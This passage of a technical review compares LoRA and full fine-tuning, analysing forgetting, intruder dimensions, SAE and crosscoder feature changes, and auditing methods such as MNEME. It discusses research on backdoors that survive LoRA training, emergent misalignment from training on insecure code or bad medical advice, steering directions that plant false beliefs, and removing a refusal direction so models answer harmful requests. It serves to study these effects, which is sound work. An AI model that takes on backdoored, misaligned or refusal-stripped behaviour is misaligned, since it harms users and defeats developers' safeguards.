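where $z$ is the neurons' original input and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The term does not vanish just because the updates are at right angles. The shifts $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a dot product of zero, but their entrywise product is $(1,-1)$. Each of the two neurons receives both shifts, and wherever its activation function is curved, the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate ones.

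## Is the low rank to blame, or does full fine-tuning do the same?

Of the mechanisms described so far, only the accidental overlaps from the random initialization of $A$ depend directly on the rank. Overlapping write directions and co-occurring features affect full fine-tuning too. If low rank were the main cause of side effects, they should increase as the rank falls, and full fine-tuning should have the fewest. But a low-rank adapter can change less of the model, which is a good reason to expect side effects to increase *with* the rank and be worst under full fine-tuning.

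Most experiments on this question measure forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Fewer compare low-rank and full fine-tuning on misalignment, where the answer looks different.

### Forgetting at equal task performance

The early evidence favoured LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B on maths and code. LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did, but at low ranks it also learned less of the new task. This left open whether LoRA causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning, or whether the model forgot less only because it learned less.

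Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models that had learned the task about equally well. They trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, every version scored between 86.8% and 87.5%. The researchers then measured how well each model still predicted text from RoBERTa's pretraining data. Full fine-tuning did more damage on all six tasks. (The match in accuracy was looser elsewhere. On a test of social common sense, full fine-tuning scored 65.0% and rank 64 scored 61.7%.)

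This contradicts the simple version of the claim that low rank is to blame. But the order reversed when the six tasks were trained one after another, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. Full fine-tuning then retained the earlier tasks best, and the lowest-rank adapters lost the most.

LoRA tends to preserve what a model already does, which is not always desirable. For example, developers may hope that further training will remove a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that backdoors often survive LoRA training on a new task, while full fine-tuning erases more of them. It also finds that low rank alone does not explain well when backdoors survive.

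### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues trace much of LoRA's forgetting to a particular change in the weights. To find it, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The vectors $u_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_i$. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that has a large singular value and resembles none of the original matrix's singular vectors. The researchers take the fine-tuned matrix's ten strongest singular vectors and count those whose cosine with every original singular vector is below a threshold such as 0.5.

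An intruder can lie within the space that the original vectors span. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original vectors has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.016$ with each.

Low rank makes intruders more likely because it concentrates the change in fewer directions. Suppose two updates each have a total size of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared singular values. One is spread evenly over 16 directions, so it has a strength of $10/\sqrt{16}=2.5$ in each. The other is spread evenly over 400 directions, so it has a strength of $10/\sqrt{400}=0.5$ in each. If the strongest term in the original matrix has a strength of 2, only the first update can add a new direction stronger than that term. The figure of 400 is realistic, since full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on MNLI produced updates with an effective rank above 400.

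The intruder counts support the claim that low rank is to blame much better than the forgetting results did. LLaMA2-7B had intruders when fine-tuned at ranks up to 256, but none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one among the ten strongest vectors.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by multiplying the strongest one in each matrix by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. The table shows some of the results, with the change in forgetting given relative to the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

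| Model and task | Rank | $\lambda$ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | 0.5 | −0.6% | −19.8% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Weakening a neighboring original singular vector instead of the intruder increased forgetting, so the improvement does not come from weakening just any strong direction.

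The paper's abstract describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to intruders, a stronger claim than these numbers support. The largest reduction in forgetting in its tables is 52%, and most are below 40%. Some of the remaining forgetting may come from weaker intruders, since the researchers scaled only one per matrix. The rank-1 row also shows that the method is limited when there is only one direction per matrix, because weakening that direction removes what the model learned about the task along with the damage.

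Intruder dimensions also can't explain why full fine-tuning on a single task caused more forgetting than LoRA, because full fine-tuning produced almost none among the top singular vectors. It seems to cause forgetting through many small changes.

The random initialization of $A$ is a poor explanation for intruders. Their number was nearly the same across five random seeds. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze $A$ at a random matrix and trained only $B$, strong intruders became much rarer, even though freezing $A$ preserves its accidental overlaps. They suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between strong and weak directions.

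Low rank doesn't guarantee an intruder either. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an adapter has to be before one appears. They multiply a trained adapter by a number $s$, so that $s=1$ is the adapter as trained, and predict an intruder above

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha/r$, $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction, and $\bar\theta$ is a number computed from the singular values of the original matrix. The important quantity is the strength of that direction relative to the original matrix. Full fine-tuning spreads its update across so many directions that each stays far below the threshold.

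They tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, at ranks 16 and 256. Its predictions were within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. Assigning every layer the median threshold of its adapter is equally accurate, but this requires measuring the thresholds first and doesn't show which layers are at risk. The formula identifies those layers with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

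A rank that is harmless in one model can be dangerous in another. Among rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral-7B. Doubling the strength of the Mistral adapter raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts what comes next, from 9.7 to 9,092. With updates of equal size, layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Using the formula to limit each layer's strength cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss on the task.

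### Rank against learning rate, scaling and layers

Developers who change the rank often change other settings too, and some of these matter more than the rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates. After five passes through the data, the models had similar accuracy, but higher learning rates had produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Forgetting also kept growing after accuracy on the task had stopped improving.

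LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so comparing them at equal rates would be unfair. For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate for each rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. With each method at its best rate, high-rank LoRA learned instruction-following and reasoning data as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Lower ranks kept up until the adapter ran out of capacity, so whether LoRA "learns less" depends on whether the adapter is large enough for the amount of data. The experiments measured only learning, so it remains unclear which method causes less forgetting at these settings.

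The scaling constant $\alpha$ also matters. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared $\alpha=2r$ with a fixed $\alpha=8$. Task accuracy was about the same, but with the fixed value, even high-rank models had intruder dimensions, and forgetting was much worse.

Their main comparison of ranks also varied the learning rate. To keep the overall step size constant, they held the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate at 0.0024. With $\alpha=2r$, this gives a learning rate of 0.0012 at rank 1 and about 0.00002 at rank 64. High ranks may therefore have had fewer intruders partly because their weights moved more slowly. If the runs with $\alpha=8$ used the same product, their learning rate was the same at every rank, which would fit with their intruders not disappearing.

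The choice of matrices to adapt can matter more than the rank. *GAIN* (2026) reports the rise in a model's perplexity on text outside the new domain, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. With adapters on only the output matrix of each attention layer, perplexity rose by 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. With adapters on all four attention matrices, it rose by 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16. A lower learning rate reduced the increase with all four matrices to 15.8%.

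But adapting fewer matrices can also mean the model learns less. In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapters on the attention matrices alone learned clearly less than adapters on the feed-forward blocks, even with about the same number of trained weights (250 million against 240 million). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no benefit. A developer who wants to limit the damage might therefore adapt only the feed-forward blocks, but *GAIN*'s comparison did not include feed-forward adapters.

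Other studies that vary the rank disagree even about the direction of its effect:

- In a simplified mathematical model, *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that raising the rank from 1 to 10 improves learning of a new task and increases forgetting of the old one. Once the rank exceeds the number of independent features in the new task, more rank brings little extra learning but still adds forgetting.
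- *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds almost no effect in synthetic tasks, where forgetting varied by 0.8% of its average across ranks 1 to 32. It varied by 9.9% for RoBERTa on language tasks and 18.5% for an image classifier, which leaves room for a moderate effect.
- *Merge before Forget* (2025) trained Llama-2-13B-chat on a sequence of tasks with its own method of merging adapters, and average scores were 80.9, 81.0 and 80.7 at ranks 4, 8 and 16.

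These results are easier to reconcile if rank matters mainly because it changes the strength and direction of the update. The adapter's starting point can also make a large difference to forgetting, even when task accuracy is nearly the same. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), ordinary LoRA reached 94.4% accuracy with a forgetting score of 4.3, while OLoRA, a variant that starts from directions in the pretrained weights, reached 94.3% with a score of 11.9.

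### A smaller update with the same task score

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compared two adapters that performed equally well on a maths test but differed sharply elsewhere. Both were rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on maths problems. One learned from correct solutions. The other learned from worked solutions attached to the wrong problems, with the correct final answers kept. This corrupted adapter lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed it heavily, by discarding some of its directions and storing the rest at very low precision, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than the original model's.

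Next, they ran the clean adapter and the compressed one on 72 tests. On the GSM8K questions in this set, the clean adapter scored 81.0% and the compressed one scored 81.4%. On harder maths, the clean adapter kept only 44% of the original model's accuracy, while the compressed adapter kept 97%. In distant subjects such as history and law, both stayed close to the original model's accuracy.

The 44% probably overstates the loss of ability. Most of the harder maths tests are multiple choice and allow only 32 tokens for the answer. On high-school maths, the clean adapter scored 1.1%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. Most likely, it had learned to write out its working and ran out of space before it gave a letter. On a maths test that allows 1,024 tokens, the clean adapter's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 49.5%, and the compressed adapter scored 59.0%. The habit of writing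 long solutions is still a side effect, but it is different from a loss of maths ability.

The two adapters were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression either. Scaling the clean adapter to match the size of the compressed one did not remove the gap, so size alone doesn't explain it.

Another of their experiments separates the rank during training from the rank of the final update. They trained corrupted adapters at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 16, then compressed each one to a single direction per matrix at one bit per number. After compression, the adapter trained at rank 1 scored about 60% on GSM8K, and the others scored 78% to 81%. Training at a higher rank seems to have made the useful part of the update easier to recover.

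### How much a single direction can carry

Rank 1 sounds too restrictive for anything complicated, yet it is enough for much of what developers want from fine-tuning. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. They compared it with a full fine-tune on three benchmarks:

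| Benchmark | Original | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500, maths problems | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter has one read and one write direction for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers, or 448 pairs, so this result does not mean that reasoning is a single direction in the model. Only 22% of the pairs responded to one clearly recognisable thing, such as the word "Wait". Most of the others fired for broader or mixed sets of inputs, as one would expect if each direction has to serve several features. Ward and colleagues showed that a low-rank adapter can produce a large gain, but they did not measure forgetting, so their result does not show what else changed.

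Rank 1 may be enough for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward instead of example answers. When Thinking Machines trained models this way on maths problems, rank-1 LoRA was as accurate as full fine-tuning. Their explanation is that each attempt yields only about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies information with every token, so it can use up an adapter's capacity much sooner. Again, they did not test for side effects.

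One direction can also be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds only one write direction to the whole model. Rao and colleagues reused this set-up, which compensates for the low rank with a very large scaling constant. With $\alpha=256$ and $r=1$, the model multiplies $BA$ by 256. In Rao and colleagues' rank-32 set-up, with $\alpha=64$, the factor is 2. So the rank-1 result shows that one strong direction is sufficient, but it provides little evidence about whether lower rank makes misalignment more likely.

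### Misalignment after LoRA and after full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) made the more direct comparison in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure-code data with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using the same prompts, batch size and number of steps. Of all answers to the eight standard questions, 3.4% were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned model had also learned to write insecure code.

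The best evidence for blaming the low rank comes from how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations along a direction that makes a model's answers more misaligned when added to it. Drake and Eberstadt found that the cosine between the movement and this direction was +0.17 at rank 1 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. On a different set of prompts, all the values for the instruction-tuned model were negative, but full fine-tuning was still the lowest, so the order is more trustworthy than the signs.

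Yet low rank is not necessary for misalignment. Full fine-tuning of the same model on bad medical advice made about 19% of its answers misaligned. Turner and colleagues had already found misalignment after full fine-tuning on harmful text of this kind.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how many directions each method can change. A general tendency towards harm makes insecure code more likely, so strengthening it lowers the training loss. LoRA strengthens this tendency because it can change only a few directions, while full fine-tuning can change enough of them to learn the narrow coding habit directly. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so learning to give it is much closer to learning the general tendency, and full fine-tuning strengthens that tendency too. On their account, low rank causes misalignment only when the training task is far from the general tendency.

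The account fits their results, but the experiment changed more than the rank. The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, and they found that the effect within LoRA also depended on the learning rate. They also used a variant of LoRA that multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt r$, which is 11.3 in their set-up instead of the 2 given by the standard formula. This larger multiplier could produce some of the same difference. All of the evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family, so the contrast may not hold in other models.

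## What changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned?

Forgetting scores and misalignment rates describe how a fine-tuned model behaves, but not which of its features moved. To find that out, researchers run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations. The amount of change they find depends heavily on the comparison method.

### Similar activations, different SAE features

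In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four separate tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, grade-school maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Tool calling had 50 training examples and the others had 2,000 each. Chopra then compared the original and fine-tuned models' activations on held-out examples at three of the 26 layers. Their average cosine similarity never fell below 0.96.

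Next, Chopra passed both sets of activations through an SAE that Google had trained on the original model. The SAE stayed fixed, so any difference in its output came from the fine-tuned model. For the sentence task, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' SAE features fell from 0.874 at layer 7 to 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for layer 22.) For the maths and refusal models, it was about 0.71 at layer 22.

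Chopra reads this as a large change that is not visible in the raw activations. But an SAE's thresholds can turn a small shift into a large one. Suppose an SAE sets every entry below 1 to zero, and four entries are (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) before fine-tuning and (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) after it. Fine-tuning has moved no entry by more than 0.2, and the two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The thresholds turn them into (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) and (1.1, 0, 1.1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

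The raw cosine can be just as misleading, because it can stay high after a large change. Suppose every activation has a part of length 10 that is the same for all inputs, and a part of length 2 that depends on the input. If fine-tuning replaced the second part with a vector of the same length at right angles to it, the cosine would still be 100/104, or about 0.96. So neither 0.96 nor 0.557 is very informative on its own. Chopra did not run a useful control, which would be to shift the original activations by random vectors of the same length as the real changes and measure how far the SAE cosine falls.

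### Drift directions and collateral features

To find out what had changed, Chopra subtracted the old activation from the new one at each token and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences varied most. At layer 7, the strongest of these drift directions accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, it accounted for 17% to 33%. This was full fine-tuning, so activations can change mostly along one direction even when nothing limits the rank of the update. (A few tokens with extreme activations could also produce this pattern. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that such tokens make up less than 1% of activations but cause large errors.)

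Chopra then used a flip test to link drift directions to features. The test adds a drift direction to 500 of the original model's activations, at a strength of one standard deviation of the observed drift, and counts the SAE features that switch on or off. For each direction that flipped unusually many features, Chopra took the ten features it flipped most often. A language model sorted these features into seven groups by their published labels. The "collateral" group was for features unrelated to an assistant's tasks, such as trivia about particular people or places.

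| Task | Collateral features, layer 7 | Collateral features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Maths | 5 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 6 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Tool calling | 4 of 10 | 6 of 50 |

These counts are weak evidence for Chopra's conclusion that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features whatever the task, though the conclusion may well be true. Half of the flipped features at layer 7 of the maths model were collateral, but that was only five features. The share also depends on the size of the SAE. For tool calling at layer 22, it was 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,000 features and 12% with one of 262,000. The counts also lack a base rate. If 30% of the whole dictionary is trivia, about 30% of a random sample should be trivia too.

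Another of Chopra's findings, that refusal training mainly affects early layers, follows from how the features were counted. The refusal model had three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Each direction contributed ten features, so the totals had to be 30 and 10.

### A shift that appears on every prompt

Chopra subtracted the average difference before looking for drift directions. Subtracting it removes any change that is the same on every input, but after narrow fine-tuning, the average can be the most informative part. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 ordinary web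 texts, then averaged the difference in activations across texts at each of the first five tokens.

These averages revealed the training topic, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added one of the averages to the activations of a model trained on the baking facts, the model wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent that could see such results and send five prompts to the models identified the general topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

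Gradient spillover alone would shift a model's activations the same way on every prompt, and narrow fine-tuning does seem to produce something like this. The researchers attribute it to overfitting: because every training example shares a topic, the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they reset the activations' component along the average shift to its value in the original model. They did this in three fine-tuned models. All three then predicted their training data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also removed most of the shift.

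Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Most emergent misalignment experiments use narrowly fine-tuned models, which may show a stronger constant shift than a developer would get from a varied dataset.

### What the adapter itself adds

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K tried to separate what a LoRA adapter contributes from what was already there. Prasanth trained adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions with answers, then ran 2,000 of these same examples through the model with and without each adapter and subtracted:

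$$h_\Delta = h_{adapted} - h_{base}$$

The paper treats $h_\Delta$ as $BAx$, but $h_\Delta$ also includes the effects of earlier changes as later layers process them. It still isolates the adapters' total effect, because nothing else differs between the two runs.

Prasanth trained 24 SAEs on these differences, one for each rank at each of six layers, and compared their directions with those of Google's SAE for the base model. Each dictionary had 16,384 directions. The average cosine similarity between an adapter direction and its closest match in the base model's dictionary was only about 0.07, and at most 0.02% of adapter directions had a match above 0.7. Prasanth concludes that adapters use a largely separate part of the activation space, which tools made for the base model may not cover.

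But the comparison with chance is wrong. The paper puts the expected value for random directions at about 0, which is right for a single random pair but not for the best match among 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, a random pair has a cosine of typical size

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}}\approx 0.017$$

and the largest of 16,384 such cosines is about four times that, or 0.066. The reported median was also about 0.066. The typical adapter direction therefore matches the base dictionary exactly as well as a random direction would. That could mean the adapter's features are new. It could also mean that many entries of the new SAEs never moved far from their random starting values, which is a real risk with a big dictionary and only about a million training tokens.

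Prasanth also compared the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of about 74 degrees between the two subspaces. Two random subspaces of this size would have an average angle of about 77 degrees, so this result is also close to chance.

The missing baseline is a comparison between two SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made one for Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, differing only in random seed, shared just 30% of their features. That is far more than Prasanth's 0.02%, but it shows that dictionaries can match poorly even when the model is the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that don't recur have little individual effect, but the low-dimensional subspaces behind them do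 recur. So it is safer to compare groups of features than single ones.

Prasanth's other main result is that the base model's SAE could not reconstruct the adapter's contribution. Its error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the length of $h_\Delta$, so returning zero would have been more accurate. The new SAEs had errors of 0.34 to 0.65. But Google trained the base model's SAE on whole activations, and the SAE adds a fixed vector, $b_{dec}$, to every reconstruction, which makes little sense for a difference between two activations. The error was largest at layer 5, where the differences were shortest, as one would expect if the fixed vector contributed to it.

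The average length of $h_\Delta$ depended more on depth than on rank. At rank 4, it grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38, and at rank 32 it grew from 22 to 331. Higher ranks involved more features at layer 38, with about 42 active per token at rank 32 compared with 30 at rank 4. The angle between the dictionaries stayed near 74 degrees at every rank. The study had only one run per rank, and the adapted models gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so it cannot connect these features to a side effect.

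### New directions or existing ones?

It is still unclear whether adapters add new directions or reweight existing ones, and the answer depends on what counts as new. The existing directions usually span the whole space, so any direction an adapter could write, even an intruder dimension, is a combination of them. Calling a direction new is useful only if rebuilding it takes many existing features, or if the original model's later layers do not respond to it.

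Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning reweights existing features. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by only about 7 to 9 percentage points. On tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, the SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations well, but largely with different features. Between 10% and 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Thresholds probably account for some of this difference, as in Chopra's comparison.

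Their experiment on refusal is stronger evidence, because it changes the model's behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. When they removed this combined direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the true refusal direction. When they instead used the 64 features that responded most in the *base* model, about 70% of answers remained safe.

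So the chat model's refusals depend partly on features that already existed but now respond to different inputs. However, the reconstruction's cosine with the true direction was 0.51, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length.

#### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on the original model can only describe the new one in old terms. A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once, avoids this limit. It gives each input a single list of feature strengths $f_j$, but each feature has two directions, one per model:

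$$\hat h_{base}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base}, \qquad \hat h_{tuned}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{tuned}$$

(This omits the fixed bias vectors.) If training shrinks $d_j^{base}$ to zero while $d_j^{tuned}$ stays long, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The original crosscoders use the sparsity penalty

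$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{tuned}\rVert\right)$$

If a feature is weak in the base model, setting its base direction to zero can reduce the penalty more than it increases the error. The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two entries, one for each model, because the penalty is the same either way. The researchers found such pairs with identical directions. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model's activations. BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, removed most of these errors because duplicates count toward the limit.

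Even the improved crosscoder missed much of what fine-tuning had changed. The researchers replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with the base model's, then measured how much of the resulting change in output they could undo. Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the chat model undid 59% of the change over whole answers, while adding only what it had failed to reconstruct undid slightly more. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

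Forty percent of the features specific to the chat model fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This fits the earlier argument that a read direction can pick up the chat format.

Crosscoders have more trouble detecting the changes from narrow fine-tuning because these changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss term for the difference between the base and fine-tuned models and reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that might differ. They found a feature linked to the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models they tested, while older crosscoders did so in four to six. No feature stood out when they compared two identical copies of a model, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

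They then added the directions they had found to the original models. One original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed that they do after the researchers added the direction from the model trained on false baking facts. Adding directions from the emergent misalignment models made the original models misaligned too. The later layers could already turn these directions into the behaviour, so fine-tuning did not have to create that ability.

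Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a feature it already has. Reasoning models, for example, often backtrack, dropping one line of thought to try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to a reasoning model derived from it, but not when added to the base model itself. The direction existed before fine-tuning, but the later layers had learned to use it differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that training on reasoning repurposes shared features and also suppresses features that only the base model uses.

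Most of this evidence comes from chat or reasoning training, which changes a model far more broadly than a small adapter does. Blackwell studied LoRA directly in a newsletter article, *The Pattern Holds*. For an adapter trained on the writings of Marcus Aurelius, 15 of the 286 active features (5.2%) fired only with the adapter, and 13 of those 15 had almost no effect individually. For an adapter trained on twelve styles of advertising, 81 of 664 features (12.2%) fired only with the adapter, while 254 fired only without it. Most of the measured effect came from groups of features that fired both with and without the adapter but changed in strength. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing features, and adds more new ones when the task is further from what the model already does. But the advertising SAE had 12,000 entries and only 2,400 training examples, so it could have memorised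 its data, and the exact percentages are unreliable.

### From changed features to named side effects

In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell trained rank-16 adapters for a 70-billion-parameter model on four sets of texts and found that how much the model's features changed did not predict how much its output changed. Four sets are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a useful audit has to consider what the changed features represent.

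Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to do this without access to the fine-tuning data. Their method, MNEME, has four steps:

1. Train a crosscoder on one middle layer of the original and the fine-tuned model, using about 200 million tokens of general text. This gives roughly 100,000 features.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to each model's activations, to find those that fine-tuning made stronger or weaker.
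3. Have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most and describe what they have in common.
4. Have a language model shorten each description to a label such as "chemistry" or "law", then match the labels to the subjects of a benchmark.

They tested it in three settings. The first was unlearning, in which they trained models to lose knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons. As a side effect, Llama 3 8B's score in professional medicine fell from 74.6% to 25.7%, about chance level. The second was benign fine-tuning, where training on harmless instructions makes a model more willing to help with harmful ones. The third was emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. The baseline was GPT-4o, which predicted the side effects from a description of the fine-tuning's subject.

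| Setting | MNEME, as summarised in the introduction | MNEME, detailed results | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | up to 95% | 88% to 98% | 41% to 47% |
| Benign fine-tuning | 85% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 50% | 68.2% | 27.9% |

The paper does not explain why the summary and the detailed results differ. In both, MNEME did best on unlearning and worst on emergent misalignment. Developers most need such a tool for emergent misalignment, because its side effects are the hardest to guess. For benign fine-tuning, MNEME's detailed result was slightly worse than that of GPT-4o, which guessed without access to the model's activations.

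These percentages also measure less than the word "accuracy" suggests. For benchmark subjects, Kassem and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{|\text{degraded subjects that MNEME named}|}{|\text{degraded subjects}|}$$

This is usually called recall, and it does not penalise false alarms. The benchmark in the unlearning test, MMLU, has 57 subjects. If ten of them had degraded, a method that predicted all 57 would degrade would score 100% while being wrong about 47. Some of the declines were also small. In one model, college chemistry fell from 49% to 45%, a difference of four questions out of a hundred, which could easily be noise.

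For the insecure-code model, the MNEME paper also reports precision, the share of named subjects that had really degraded. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, MNEME's precision was 91.5%. But random guessing scored 100%, which suggests that nearly every subject counted as degraded, so few false alarms were possible. MNEME's accuracy was 92.2% and its recall 63.0%, although the two should be equal by the paper's own definition.

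The 68.2% for emergent misalignment comes from a different procedure. A language model compared the feature descriptions with prompts and answers from the misalignment tests, and the researchers checked how many of the matching features had grown stronger. The result shows that many features related to already known misbehaviour grew stronger, but not that an auditor who had never seen the bad answers would have picked those features out of more than 100,000.

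## Does overlap between features predict which unrelated behaviours change?

The MNEME results suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens many features related to misbehaviour, but they do not explain why. If overlap between features is the reason, training should cause more misalignment the closer harmful features lie to the trained ones, which researchers can test. The main alternative explanation is that training strengthens a shared representation of what kind of person is speaking, and that this causes the unrelated behaviours.

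### Insecure-code features lie close to toxic ones

Minegishi and colleagues tested the overlap account on Gemma-2 2B, 9B and 27B, Llama-3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code.

To find the insecure-code features, the researchers showed the model each code sample, followed by a request to classify it as insecure or secure. They passed the last token's activation through a published SAE and selected the 100 features whose activity correlated most strongly with the correct label. They chose 100 secure-code features the same way, and 100 toxic features by comparing very toxic texts with harmless ones.

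They then found the closest toxic feature for each insecure-code feature and averaged the cosines:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

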